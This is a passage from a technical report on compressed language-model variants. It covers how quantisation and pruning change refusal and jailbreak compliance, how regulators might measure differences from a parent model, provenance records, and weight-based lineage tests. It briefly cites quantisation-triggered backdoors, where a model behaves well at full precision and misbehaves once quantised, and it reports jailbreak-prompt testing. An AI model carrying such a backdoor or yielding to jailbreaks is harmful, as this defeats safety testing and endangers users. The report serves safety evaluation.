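where a is a fitted constant. Question answering needed a longer formula with separate terms for the length of training and the amount of distinct text. Its loss rose by 0.29, 2.55 and 4.85 nats in Gemma students of 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters when the training repeated the same text about twelve times. With nine times as much distinct text and the same length of training, the loss fell by about 1 nat in each. That gain did not extend to two other sets of questions, where the students still ended up worse than they had started. All these changes are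 relative to the student before distillation, so they do not measure how closely it resembles its teacher.

The formulas can help a developer decide which variants are worth building if it has already compressed and measured similar models. They would not have predicted the losses of the Ministral 3 variants, which were trained on trillions of tokens after pruning. On question answering, choosing between methods by a fixed order of preference worked as well as choosing by predicted losses.

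### Refusals after quantisation

Studies of whether quantised models still refuse harmful requests have reached different conclusions. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) describes two earlier audits. Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) tested 66 quantised variants and found that no method was consistently safest. Kadadekar (2026) found that refusal rates changed by up to 57 percentage points in some low-bit copies, but by no more than 3 in any copy in Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format from the program llama.cpp.

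Kaya suspected that these audits might disagree because refusal is fragile. Any small disturbance of the weights, including rounding, might change it in a direction that depends on the model. To test this, Kaya rounded three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters to 4 bits, with one scale for every 64 weights. One test began the model's reply with a few words of agreement and measured how often the model went on to give harmful content. The other used 400 jailbreak prompts, written to get around refusals, and let the model begin its own reply. The table gives the change from the 16-bit original in percentage points.

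| Model | Harmful content after a compliant start | Compliance with jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 (significant) | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | −10.3 (significant) |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | +3.8 |

Of the three models, quantisation made one easier to misuse in one test, made another comply less in the other test, and had no clear effect on the third. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreak prompts fell from 45.0% to 34.8% after quantisation, but its refusal rate for harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

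Kaya then compared the real rounding error with artificial errors of the same size, which were either the real errors in shuffled order or random numbers. The artificial errors shifted Qwen2.5-3B by an average of 0.4 points and Llama-3.2-3B by −1.1, so the size of the error does not explain the results. Reversing the sign of the real error moved each model in the opposite direction, though neither reversal was significant by itself. The effect seems to depend on exactly how each weight was rounded, which would explain why two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently.

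The results varied with the 4-bit method. AWQ, which uses sample data to choose the rounded values, reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B (+4.8 points) but not the one in Llama-3.2-3B (+1.0, not significant). Q4_K_M produced no significant shift in either model. No 8-bit copy showed a significant shift after correction for the number of tests.

A standard quality check could miss such a change. When Kaya added only half of the rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B, the model's loss on harmless text rose by 0.005 nats per token, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 points.

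The direction of Kaya's results is more certain than their size. An AI judge put the increase in harmful content from Qwen2.5-3B at 6.2 points. Kaya read a sample and put it at 19.4, with a confidence interval from 6 to 33. The two disagreed mostly about replies that the 128-token limit had cut off. All three models are also small, and Kaya was the only human who labelled replies.

A model's refusal rate can also stay nearly the same while its responses to many individual requests change. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports an experiment that quantised the KV cache, the intermediate values a model stores for earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them, but not the weights. Mistral-7B refused 114 of 320 harmful requests (35.6%) with a 16-bit cache and 107 (33.4%) with a 4-bit cache. With the 4-bit cache, it complied with 23 requests it had previously refused and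 refused 16 it had previously answered.

Some changes of this kind are to be expected. Kaya found that an 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B gave an identical reply to only 8% of the prompts with a compliant start, and the judge's verdict changed for 9.6% of them, although the overall rate hardly moved. Many replies are close to the border between refusal and compliance, so a tiny disturbance can tip them either way. Mistral-7B complied with 6.1% of the requests it had previously refused when its cache was 8-bit and 20.2% when it was 4-bit, so the 4-bit cache had an effect beyond this background level.

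Gemma-2-9B hardly changed with a 4-bit cache, complying with only 0.4% of the requests it had previously refused. At 2 bits, its refusal rate fell from 72.8% to 13.4%. Llama-3.1-8B complied at 3 bits with 12% of the requests it had refused at 16 bits, even though its overall refusal rate rose from 65.3% to 76.6%, which on its own would suggest that the model had become safer.

The choice of parent can affect a variant's refusal rate more than its precision does. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), five models refused between 10.2% and 74.9% of harmful medical requests at 16 bits, a wider range than any change from quantisation. Two of the five became substantially worse at 4 bits. One was Meditron-7B, a medical model without instruction training, whose refusal rate was already the lowest of the five at 10.2% and fell to 7.3%.

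Attackers can also exploit quantisation. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues (2024, 2025), who built models that behave well at full precision but misbehave once a user quantises them, so testing the parent would not reveal the problem.

### Refusals after pruning

Pruning can reduce refusals much more than moderate quantisation does. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models refused between 66% and 97% of unsafe prompts before pruning and between 29% and 51% afterwards.

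The models lost even more of their other abilities, keeping at most 7% of their original score on the school mathematics questions of GSM8K and at most 5% on function calling (writing a correct request to a software tool). This affects how to read the refusal figures, because a badly damaged model may fail to refuse and still give no useful help. Dhoka and colleagues counted refusals by looking for typical phrases and did not judge whether the other answers were harmful.

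After brief retraining on 4.48 million tokens of answers written by the unpruned models, the pruned models recovered 62% to 98% of their original function-calling score but only 29% to 58% of their original mathematics score. Ministral 3 had hundreds of thousands of times as much training, which may be why its variants did so much better.

The retraining data also affected what the model refused. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. Retraining on a mixture that included safety examples restored its excessive caution. With no safety examples in the mixture, the model refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. A common way to summarise such results is to average the refusal rate on unsafe prompts and the compliance rate on harmless ones:

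original: (0.97 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.73

retrained without safety examples: (0.50 + 0.94) / 2 = 0.72

The two scores are almost equal, although the first model fails to refuse only 3% of the unsafe prompts and the second fails to refuse half. Dhoka and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both rates.

Pruning does not have to weaken refusals. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) describes a way to choose which weights to remove to make a model safer, and reports that it raised one refusal rate from 55.7% to 93.2%. A developer who prunes to save memory chooses weights for a different reason, so this result does not show that ordinary pruning is safe.

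Refusal is also distinct from truthfulness. Ministral 3 3B's lower TriviaQA score means that it answers fewer factual questions correctly, but the score doesn't distinguish wrong answers from "I don't know". A tester would have to count these separately to find out whether compression makes a model more likely to invent facts.

### Comparing capability profiles

To decide whether a variant is still "the same" model, a regulator needs to measure how much it differs from its parent. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two measures, one for broad abilities and one for individual answers.

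The measure of broad abilities starts with a capability profile, which lists the model's levels in four areas. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, define these areas as attention and search; comprehension and compositional expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. They propose measuring the levels with Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe), which labels test questions by how much of each ability they require. A model's level depends on how well it does as the questions become harder.

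The difference between the original profile and the altered one is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences in each area:

distance = Σ | original level − altered level |

Suppose a model has levels of 4.0, 4.5, 3.5 and 4.0, and a variant has 3.8, 4.2, 3.5 and 4.6. The distance between them is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.6 = 1.1. Improvements and losses count equally, so a variant that got much better at mathematics, as Ministral 3 14B did, could be as far from its parent as one that got much worse.

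Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this distance to alternatives because it adds up over successive changes. If one round of pruning lowers a level by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.2, the total distance is 0.5. Taking only the largest change in any area would miss a gradual decline spread over several areas. But the distances add up only when successive changes go in the same direction. If pruning lowers a level by 1.0 and distillation then raises it by 0.8, the steps add up to 1.8, but the finished variant is 0.2 from its parent. For a model made by alternating pruning and distillation, the result depends on whether one compares the model with its parent or adds up the steps.

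### Comparing individual answers

Two models can get the same score by answering different questions correctly. If a parent and its variant each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly, they might miss the same 20, or each might miss a different 20, so that one is right and the other wrong on 40 questions. Mistral's parent model and its 14B variant both score 71.6 on MBPP, but they may not solve the same programming problems.

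Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement, or CAPA, measures this kind of difference. Goel and colleagues (2025) developed it, and Pacchiardi and colleagues propose using it to compare an altered model with its original. The formula is

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is the amount that two unrelated models would reach simply because both are often right. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and each question has k options, it is

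expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

The first term is the chance that both models are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option. With four options there are three wrong ones, hence the division by 3. For two models with an accuracy of 0.8,

0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2) / 3 = 0.64 + 0.013 = 0.653

If the two models choose the same option on 75% of the questions, then

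CAPA = (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.28

A CAPA score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they agree perfectly. Two different wrong answers do not count as agreement. If two models are each right 80% of the time and agree on 95% of questions, their CAPA is about 0.86. If they agree on 75%, most of that agreement is what one would expect from any two models with the same accuracy.

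The worked example uses the simpler, discrete version of CAPA, which uses only the option each model chooses. The full version uses the probabilities the models give to all the options. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds the results. It sets p₁ and p₂ to the average probability each model gives to the correct options. Goel and colleagues found that the full version better predicts the effects of similarity between models.

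The full version of CAPA can give two identical models a score of 0 when they are uncertain. Suppose a model always gives 0.8 to the correct option and divides the rest equally among the other three. Comparing it with an exact copy gives an observed agreement of 0.8² + 3 × 0.067², or 0.653. This equals the expected agreement, so CAPA is 0. Anyone using the full version on a variant should therefore first calculate the parent's score against itself, which may be well below 1.

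### Which measure to use, and where to draw the line

Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles over CAPA for deciding whether a model is new. European law defines general-purpose models by their ability to do a wide range of tasks, and a profile measures broad abilities. CAPA's results depend heavily on which questions are chosen. A few benchmarks would cover only a narrow part of the model's behaviour, and covering all of it would take an impractical number. Profiles also predict performance on unfamiliar tasks, and a regulator could reuse the tests that establish whether a model is general-purpose.

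CAPA remains useful for detecting narrow changes, but CAPA and capability level can lead to different conclusions about how much a variant differs from its parent. For example, a variant might match its parent's answers on all questions up to some level of difficulty and then do far better on the next level. Its answers would differ on only a few questions, but its capability level would rise considerably.

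Neither measure covers refusals well. After quantisation, Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak prompts about 10 percentage points less often, although its loss on harmless text rose by only 0.038 nats per token. A capability profile would probably have shown little change. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of propensities, which are what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, but leave the details to future work. This addition seems essential for safety purposes.

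The threshold for either measure is left to policymakers, without data on how many altered models would count as new at each possible value. The threshold cannot be zero, because even a single model can give different answers to the same question when its software picks words at random.

Full testing is expensive, so another option is to predict the change in behaviour from the alteration itself, for example from the number of bits after quantisation. Proposed experiments would test whether this works. Results from Cheng and colleagues and from Kaya suggest that bit width alone is a poor predictor. Rounding to 4 bits raised the loss on mathematics by 0.04 nats in one model and 1.99 in another. The quantisation software also matters. One 4-bit method, GPTQ, failed completely on Qwen2.5-3B and raised its loss by 9.3 nats. AWQ raised it by only 0.08 with the same number of bits per weight, so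 a rule based on bit width would rate both copies as equally close to their parent.

### Does compression usually make a model worse?

Pacchiardi and colleagues expect pruning without retraining to worsen performance, and the evidence mostly supports them. Dhoka and colleagues saw mathematics and function calling collapse in all four of their models, and Cheng and colleagues found large performance losses in many other models. But light pruning can do almost no harm, as when OLMo-3-32B lost 30% of its weights.

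How closely a quantised model behaves like its parent depends on the number of bits. At 8 and 6 bits, Cheng and colleagues could not distinguish the quantised models from the originals by their loss. At 4 bits the degradation ranged from negligible to serious, and at 3 bits simple rounding left most models unusable.

A variant that is pruned and then trained at length can outperform its parent on some measures. Ministral 3 14B scores lower than its parent on ten of the 15 measures, equals it on one and beats it on four, including MATH by a wide margin. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat distillation as a separate kind of change, so this result does not contradict them. But a regulator cannot assume that a variant is weaker than its parent just because it was made by pruning. Using the parent's test results as an upper limit on its variants' abilities would have underestimated all three sizes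 of Ministral 3 in mathematics.

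## Names, hashes and records of descent

A variant can behave differently from its parent, so a test result is useful only if people know exactly which model the tester used. A cooperative developer can tell them, but the usual methods vary greatly in precision. Some identify a particular set of weights, others describe where the weights came from, and few do both.

### Names, dates and aliases

A product name is the least precise identifier. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Stance Detection on Financial Targets* (2025) calls one of its test models "Mistral 3 Small", "Mistral Small 3" and "Mistral3:24B" within a few lines. The last name would fit a different model equally well: Mistral Small 3.1, the parent of Ministral 3.

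Names often omit the precision too. *Ministral 3*, Mistral's list of the nine models on Hugging Face, shows 8-bit weights for the instruct models and 16-bit weights for the base and reasoning models, but their names don't show this. NVIDIA's *Ministral 14B Instruct 2512* offers the 14B instruct model under a slightly different name and links to a repository whose name ends in "FP8", which no name in Mistral's list does. The weights may well be the same, but nobody could tell from the names. Anyone can also reuse a name. Another Hugging Face account hosts a repository called *Ministral 3 8B Base 2512* with the text of Mistral's model card.

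A dated API identifier is more specific. The stance-detection study used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini-2025-04-14, where the date marks a snapshot of the model. Providers normally promise to keep a dated snapshot unchanged, so two researchers who use the same identifier months apart should get the same model, though they have to trust the provider on this. The identifier also doesn't show the model's parent, its precision or its number of parameters, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

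An alias is a name that the provider can redirect to newer weights. If "assistant-latest" points to a January snapshot until the provider redirects it in March, a company that tested the alias in February will then be relying on a model it has never tested, even though its own code hasn't changed. Customers like aliases because they get improvements without any work, but a test report should name the snapshot behind the alias on the day of the test. Owners of Hugging Face repositories can also replace files under an unchanged name. Each revision has its own commit identifier, so a report that quotes it identifies exactly which files the tester used.

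### Hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short string that software calculates from every byte of a file. For example, a file might contain four weights, stored as the whole numbers 3, 5, 7 and 1. A toy hash starts with a total of zero. For each number in turn, it multiplies the total by 31, adds the number, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997.

| File | Contents | Toy hash |
|---|---|---|
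| Original | 3, 5, 7, 1 | 678 |
| One weight changed | 4, 5, 7, 1 | 559 |
| Same weights, new format | 4, 3, 5, 7, 1 | 877 |
| Unrelated model | 8, 2, 6, 4 | 163 |

The third file begins with a count of the weights, as a different file format might, and then lists exactly the same weights as the original, but its hash is different. Someone who saw only the four hashes could not tell which files were related.

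With only 997 possible results, the toy function will often give two different files the same hash. SHA-256, a function in common use, has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, or about 10⁷⁷, and nobody has published two different files that share one. Matching SHA-256 hashes are therefore almost conclusive evidence that two files are identical, while different hashes show only that the files differ in at least one bit. Every pruned or quantised copy has a different hash from its parent, and so does an unaltered model saved in another format. Developers could avoid the problem with formats by hashing the weights instead of the file, using an agreed order and number type. That would not help with quantisation, which changes the weights.

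Large models usually come in several files, so a complete record needs a hash for each. Hashes of the weight files don't cover the standing instructions, sampling settings or filters, which are also part of a model version. One hash can also cover several models, as with the *Star Elastic* file, which contains three. An API user has no file to hash, so they can't use a published hash to confirm that the service runs those weights.

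### Signatures

A hash doesn't show who published a file. An intruder who replaces a model on a website can also replace the hash displayed beside it. Digital signatures address this problem. The developer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key and the file's hash to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. A stranger who copied Mistral's model name and card still couldn't produce a valid Mistral signature for altered weights.

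Any change to a signed model file invalidates its signature. A user who rounds the model to 4 bits can sign the resulting file, but the new signature shows who vouches for that file, not which model it was made from.

To link the two files, the user can sign a statement that contains the hash of the input, the operation and the hash of the output. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes several systems that produce such evidence. AIBoMGen creates a signed record during training, with hashes and details of the datasets and the computing environment. A dishonest developer could still sign a false statement, so other systems, including Laminator and AICert, use special hardware to attest to what happened. A buyer then has to trust the hardware instead of the developer's account of the training. The hardware also has to be in place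 when the developer makes the variant, so it can't establish the descent of models that already exist.

### Model cards and bills of materials

A model card is a document that describes a model for its users. Mistral AI's card for *Ministral 3 3B Base 2512*, for example, gives benchmark scores and instructions for running the model. Cards can also cover training data, intended uses and known limitations, but the author decides what to include.

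Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that 67% had a card, with a median length of 238 words. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, report a much higher share of models without any documentation, over 60%. Part of the difference may come from what counts as a card, since the shortest that Laufer and colleagues counted had 11 characters. They also found that a derived model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, even though the derived model has a longer history, and that about 30% of derived models have cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or a close equivalent.

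An AI bill of materials puts such information in a form that software can read. The idea comes from the software bill of materials, an inventory of the components in a program. Erfan and colleagues generated bills for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads, using a tool from the software-security organisation OWASP. The tool also scores each bill for completeness:

score = P × Σ (fields present / fields possible) × weight

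The sum runs over five categories, and P is a penalty for missing important fields. The averages were:

| Category | Weight | Fields present |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% |
| Basic information | 20 | 82% |
| Model card | 30 | 20% |
| External references | 10 | 68% |

These averages add up to about 57 points, and penalties reduced the mean score to 54.3 out of 100. The complete category means less than its score suggests, because the required fields include items such as the bill's own serial number, which the tool can supply itself. Almost every bill described the model, but only 211 of the descriptions were meaningful. About 39% of the bills listed datasets and 73% listed a licence.

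Some of the gaps may be due to the tool rather than the model's developer. For instance, none of the 97,940 bills of materials had an entry for compliance with standards. The score measures only whether a field has an entry, so a false entry counts as much as a true one.

### How Hugging Face records a parent

When an uploader names a model's parent, Hugging Face stores the relation as a tag. For a fine-tuned model, the tag begins with "base_model:finetune:" and ends with the parent's identifier. Laufer and colleagues describe four kinds of relation: fine-tuned models, quantised copies, adapters (small sets of extra weights used with an unchanged model) and merges (models made by combining the weights of several others).

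Together the tags form a family tree. The tree that Laufer and colleagues show for Granite 3.1, an IBM language model, had 147 members over five generations. The base model had 18 children, of which 5 were fine-tuned models and 13 were quantised copies. Only two of the children, both fine-tuned, had descendants.

Ministral 3 fits this scheme poorly because none of the four relations describes pruning or distillation, and because the immediate parent of the 8B base model, the short-context 14B checkpoint, has no public repository that a tag could refer to. Developers often present each size of a model as a separate base model, so Laufer and colleagues had to treat Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B as members of different families. If Mistral's three base models were listed this way, the platform would show three families instead of one.

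### How often the parent is missing

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, of which 568,496 (29.6%) had a named parent. Horwitz and colleagues had earlier found a share of just under 30%. Some of the remaining 70% were trained from scratch and have no parent, so not every missing name is an omission.

Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* that the method of derivation was missing for 167,089 (52.7%) of 317,133 language models from a January 2025 snapshot. The full snapshot had 1,048,575 entries, exactly the number of rows an Excel sheet can hold below a header, so it may have been cut off. The percentage would still be a fair guide if any lost entries resembled the rest.

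Ajibode and colleagues then trained software to predict the missing methods from each repository's tags and its configuration file, which contains the settings needed to load the model. The file for a quantised copy, for instance, often includes quantisation settings. The predictions raised the number of traceable chains of derivation from 31,795 to 131,788. This suggests that the declared relations are only a fraction of the real ones, but a predicted method is weaker evidence than a statement from the person who made the model.

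A model's configuration file sometimes names its parent. The software records where it loaded a model from in the field for the model's name or path. In one chatbot's file, this field still contains "microsoft/DialoGPT-small", although the chatbot has a different name. Ajibode and colleagues did not use such clues, because their method checks only which settings are present, not their values.

Quantised copies are hard to count. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found no single marker for them on Hugging Face, so it searched names and tags for terms such as "gguf", "gptq" and "4bit", excluding "unquantized". Such searches misclassify some models. For example, Ajibode and colleagues classed models labelled "compressed" as quantised, including some labelled "ZipNN-Compressed", but ZipNN is a lossless method that restores the original weights exactly.

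The available figures also differ in whether they count downloads or models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), quantised copies account for 4% of downloads and fine-tuned models for 21%. The share of repositories that are quantised copies could be quite different, since one popular parent may have dozens of them that few people download. Horwitz and colleagues found that quantised copies made up a large proportion of language models but less than 0.15% of vision models.

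It is not clear how often a declared parent is wrong. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues (2026) in which 96% of 1.82 million models had at least one critical metadata field missing or incorrect. That figure combines omissions with errors and covers more than parentage. Licences give some indirect evidence that uploaders don't always respect a parent's record. Laufer and colleagues found different licences in 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs. The changes were usually from restrictive to permissive terms, and some appeared to conflict with the parent's licence. Finding false claims of parentage would require testing the models themselves.

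### Proposals for public registers

A government could require developers to register their models instead of relying on what they choose to upload. *AI Model Registries*, by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, proposes national registers of frontier (the most advanced) models. Developers would have to report commercial and safety information before public deployment. Such a register would probably include many large parents but omit most of their small variants.

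In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository where developers of general-purpose models would deposit original, unmodified versions. A second voluntary register would record the main features of models that others had modified. The European Union's AI Act already provides for a database, but it covers only high-risk systems and contains only metadata, not the models themselves.

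The deposited original would help settle who is responsible for a fault. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a chatbot that assesses customers for car insurance and discriminates against some of them. An investigator would run the same tests on the original model and on the modified one. If the original also discriminates, its developer is responsible; otherwise, whoever modified it is.

For compressed models, this comparison would need many trials. Kaya found that even 8-bit rounding can change most replies, so failing to reproduce one harmful answer would prove little. Hacker and Holweg's test for liability is whether the original produces the harmful output in a statistically significant number of cases.

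An obvious objection is the cost of storage. Hacker and Holweg reply that model files range from gigabytes to terabytes, which is manageable, and that developers would not have to deposit their training data. The Ministral 3 family supports their point about size, since its nine models take up roughly 125 gigabytes at the precisions Mistral lists, and the parent adds about 48 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Storing every modified model would be much more expensive, because Hugging Face gains over 100,000 models a month, according to Horwitz and colleagues. The second register would avoid most of this cost by recording features rather than weights.

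Developers may also object that their weights are trade secrets. Hacker and Holweg answer that nobody would have to deposit a model. But if a developer had not registered a reference model, courts would presume that its original model was to blame until the developer showed otherwise, either with documentation or by presenting evidence to a neutral third party bound to secrecy. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that this presumption would need new legislation. They correctly deny that it amounts to compulsory disclosure, but it would put considerable pressure on developers to take part.

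Modifiers have less reason to join. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the AI Act does not require modifiers to tell the original developer what they have changed. It recommends that developers secure reports and audit rights by contract. A contract can work with a known business customer, but it is hard to enforce against an anonymous person who downloads a model.

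A cheaper option would be to register only hashes. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, and nobody can reconstruct a model from it. If a dispute arose, the developer could give the original file to an investigator, who would check it against the registered hash. This would prevent the developer from substituting a better-behaved model later, but it would work only if the developer had kept the file and was willing or required to hand it over.

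### A sample record

The record below is an illustration for Ministral 3 8B Base, not a document Mistral has published. The hashes are invented and shortened. The technical details come from *Ministral 3* and Mistral's list of the models.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Ministral 3 8B Base 2512 |
| Hash of weights | 7c1e…a940 |
| Immediate parent | Short-context 14B checkpoint (unreleased) |
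| Parent hash | e25b…163f |
| Original parent | Mistral Small 3.1 Base, hash 90d4…b7c8 |
| Operation | Pruned from 40 to 34 layers, with smaller hidden and feed-forward dimensions, then distilled |
| Teacher | Mistral Small 3.1 (hash of the exact version to be added) |
| Precision | 16 bits (BF16) |
| Training data added | Text and images, 1 to 3 trillion tokens (datasets to be specified) |
| Evaluation repeated | 15 capability measures, including MMLU (76.1) |
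| Evaluation inherited | None |
| Evaluation missing | Refusal of harmful requests |
| Signature | Mistral's signature over all the fields above |

Mistral could publish the hash of the 14B checkpoint without releasing the checkpoint itself. The teacher needs its own entry because the parent hash would not show which version of Mistral Small 3.1 was used.

A user who rounded this model to 4 bits would write a new record, with 7c1e…a940 as the parent hash. The operation field would give the rounding method and the number of weights that share a scale, since both affect the variant's behaviour. The user would add training data only if they had trained the rounded model further. If they had not rerun the 15 measures, they would have to list the results as inherited, so that readers would know the score of 76.1 belongs to the 16-bit model.

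## Testing whether one model descends from another

A record of descent is only as reliable as the person who wrote it. With a lineage test, an investigator looks for evidence in the model's weights or outputs. Suppose a company publishes an 8-billion-parameter model as its own work, and Mistral suspects that the company started from Ministral 3 8B. Similar benchmark scores would prove little, because competent models of the same size often score similarly. Mistral needs a measurement that would come out differently if the company had trained its model independently.

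### The null hypothesis

The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the parent's training. The investigator scores the evidence that the suspect descends from the parent, then works out how often independent models would score at least as high. That proportion is the p-value. If it is 0.01, one independent model in a hundred would score at least this high by chance.

The chance that a flagged model is a descendant depends partly on how common descendants are among the models tested, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean that chance is 99%. Suppose a platform screens 10,000 models, of which 50 descend from a certain parent, with a test that detects 88% of descendants and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. The test will flag 44 descendants and about 100 unrelated models, so more than two-thirds of the flagged models will be unrelated. A flagged model is much more likely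 to be a descendant if there were already other reasons to suspect it.

False accusations also arise when the investigator underestimates how similar independent models can be. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using a test by Nikolic and colleagues (2025). The test measures how often two models choose the same next token and compares the result with the agreement between models known to be unrelated. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied it to Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-1.4B-deduped, which were trained separately on almost the same text (the developers removed duplicate documents for the second). These independent models had a similarity of 0.798, while Pythia-1.4B and one of its fine-tuned descendants had only 0.771. The test gave the independent pair a p-value of about 0.00001. Its comparison models came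 from other families, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, so they did not show how similar two models can become by learning from the same text.

### Comparing weights

The test by Thakur and Khoury avoids this problem by using only the weights. It relies on the fact that, in most language models, each block adds its result to the vector it received instead of replacing it.

x_next = x + F(x)

Engineers call this a residual block, and F is its residual branch. In a simple feed-forward block, F multiplies the vector by a table of weights W_in, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second table W_out. Thakur and Khoury leave out the non-linear function and multiply the two tables together:

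M = W_out × W_in

M is the residual-branch product, a square matrix with as many rows and columns as the hidden dimension. For Mistral's feed-forward blocks, it would be W₂W₃ in the notation used earlier.

The product is harder to disguise than the tables. Someone who has copied a model can shuffle the order of its intermediate values by rearranging the rows of W_in and the columns of W_out in the same way. The model still computes the same outputs, but its weights will show little resemblance to the original's in a direct comparison. The two shuffles cancel out in the product, as do changes of scale, where the copier multiplies some rows of W_in by a constant and divides the matching columns of W_out by it.

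M cannot be compared directly, however, because unrelated models can share a pattern in it. During training, the numbers on the diagonal of M, from top left to bottom right, tend to become large and mostly negative. Thakur and Khoury found this pattern in six families of language models, but it did not appear when they trained a network without the step that adds x. They suggest, but do not claim to have proved, that the pattern develops because each block learns only a correction to a vector that passes through anyway.

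They remove the shared pattern by subtracting the average of the diagonal from each number on it:

R = M − (tr(M) / d) × I

This is the centring step, where tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is the hidden dimension, and I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The example below uses a hidden dimension of 2 and separates the two rows of each table with a semicolon.

| Model | M | R |
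|---|---|---|
| Parent | −3, 1; 2, −5 | 1, 1; 2, −1 |
| Fine-tuned copy | −2.9, 1.1; 1.9, −5.1 | 1.1, 1.1; 1.9, −1.1 |
| Unrelated model | −3, −4; 1, −5 | 1, −4; 1, −1 |

To compare two tables, Thakur and Khoury treat each as one long vector and calculate the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Before centring, the cosine between the parent's table and the unrelated model's is 0.72, even though the tables have only their large negative diagonals in common. After centring, that cosine falls to 0, while the cosine between the parent's table and the fine-tuned copy's is still 0.997.

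In real models the effect is much smaller. Centring lowered the average similarity between independently trained language models from 0.027 to 0.0015, and the test could distinguish related from unrelated models even without centring.

The last step is to match each block in one model with its closest counterpart in the other and average the cosines over all blocks to get the lineage score.

### Results for altered models

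In the experiment with small language models described at the start of this report, the scores of related and unrelated models did not overlap. The lowest score for any descendant was 0.855, for a model with 70% of its weights set to zero. The highest score for an unrelated model or distilled student was 0.004. Fine-tuned models averaged 0.980. Any threshold between 0.004 and 0.855 would have classified all 45 pairs correctly.

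Thakur and Khoury rounded the weights of these language models only to 8 and 6 bits. They also rounded the weights of much smaller networks that do not process language to as few as 16 levels, equivalent to 4 bits, and those copies still scored at least 0.97. Copies with 85% of their weights pruned scored as low as 0.58, closer to the unrelated networks, which scored up to 0.20.

A more realistic test compared Meta's LLaMA-2-7B with ten public models of the same shape. Two fine-tuned chat models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B, scored above 0.99. CodeLlama-7B, which Meta had trained much further on code, scored only 0.336. The seven models that other developers had trained independently all scored below 0.001. None of the three descendants was compressed.

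Thakur and Khoury disguised fine-tuned models from the LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families by shuffling their intermediate values. The lineage score changed by less than 0.0000001, while the ordinary cosine between the raw weights lost at least 0.93 of its value. Git Re-Basin, an earlier method that searches for the shuffle and undoes it, also recognised every disguised copy in their controlled experiments, but it took 76 times as long on the language models.

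A more sophisticated copier could adjust the weights to lower the score. In a small network, Thakur and Khoury lowered it to the level of an unrelated model, which raised the loss by 1.5%. Pushing it clearly below that level raised the loss by 12%. Many copiers would accept a 1.5% increase to avoid detection, so a low score does not rule out descent. Nobody has yet reported how much this attack would raise the loss of a large language model.

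### Why distilled students score as unrelated

Students that start from random weights score near zero because many different sets of weights can compute nearly the same thing, and training from a different random start leads to a different set. The low score correctly indicates that the student's weights don't descend from the parent's, but it doesn't show that the student's developer worked independently. If a licence forbids training on a model's outputs, the owner would need other evidence to show a breach.

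Some tests also use "independent" in a broader sense. Kuditipudi and colleagues test the null hypothesis that the suspect is statistically independent of the parent's training run. A student distilled from the parent is not independent in this sense, because a different training run would have produced a different parent and hence a different student. Their test could in principle detect such a student, so a positive result would not prove that anyone had copied weights.

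### Too few models to compare

To turn a lineage score into a p-value, the investigator has to compare the suspect with independently trained models:

p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

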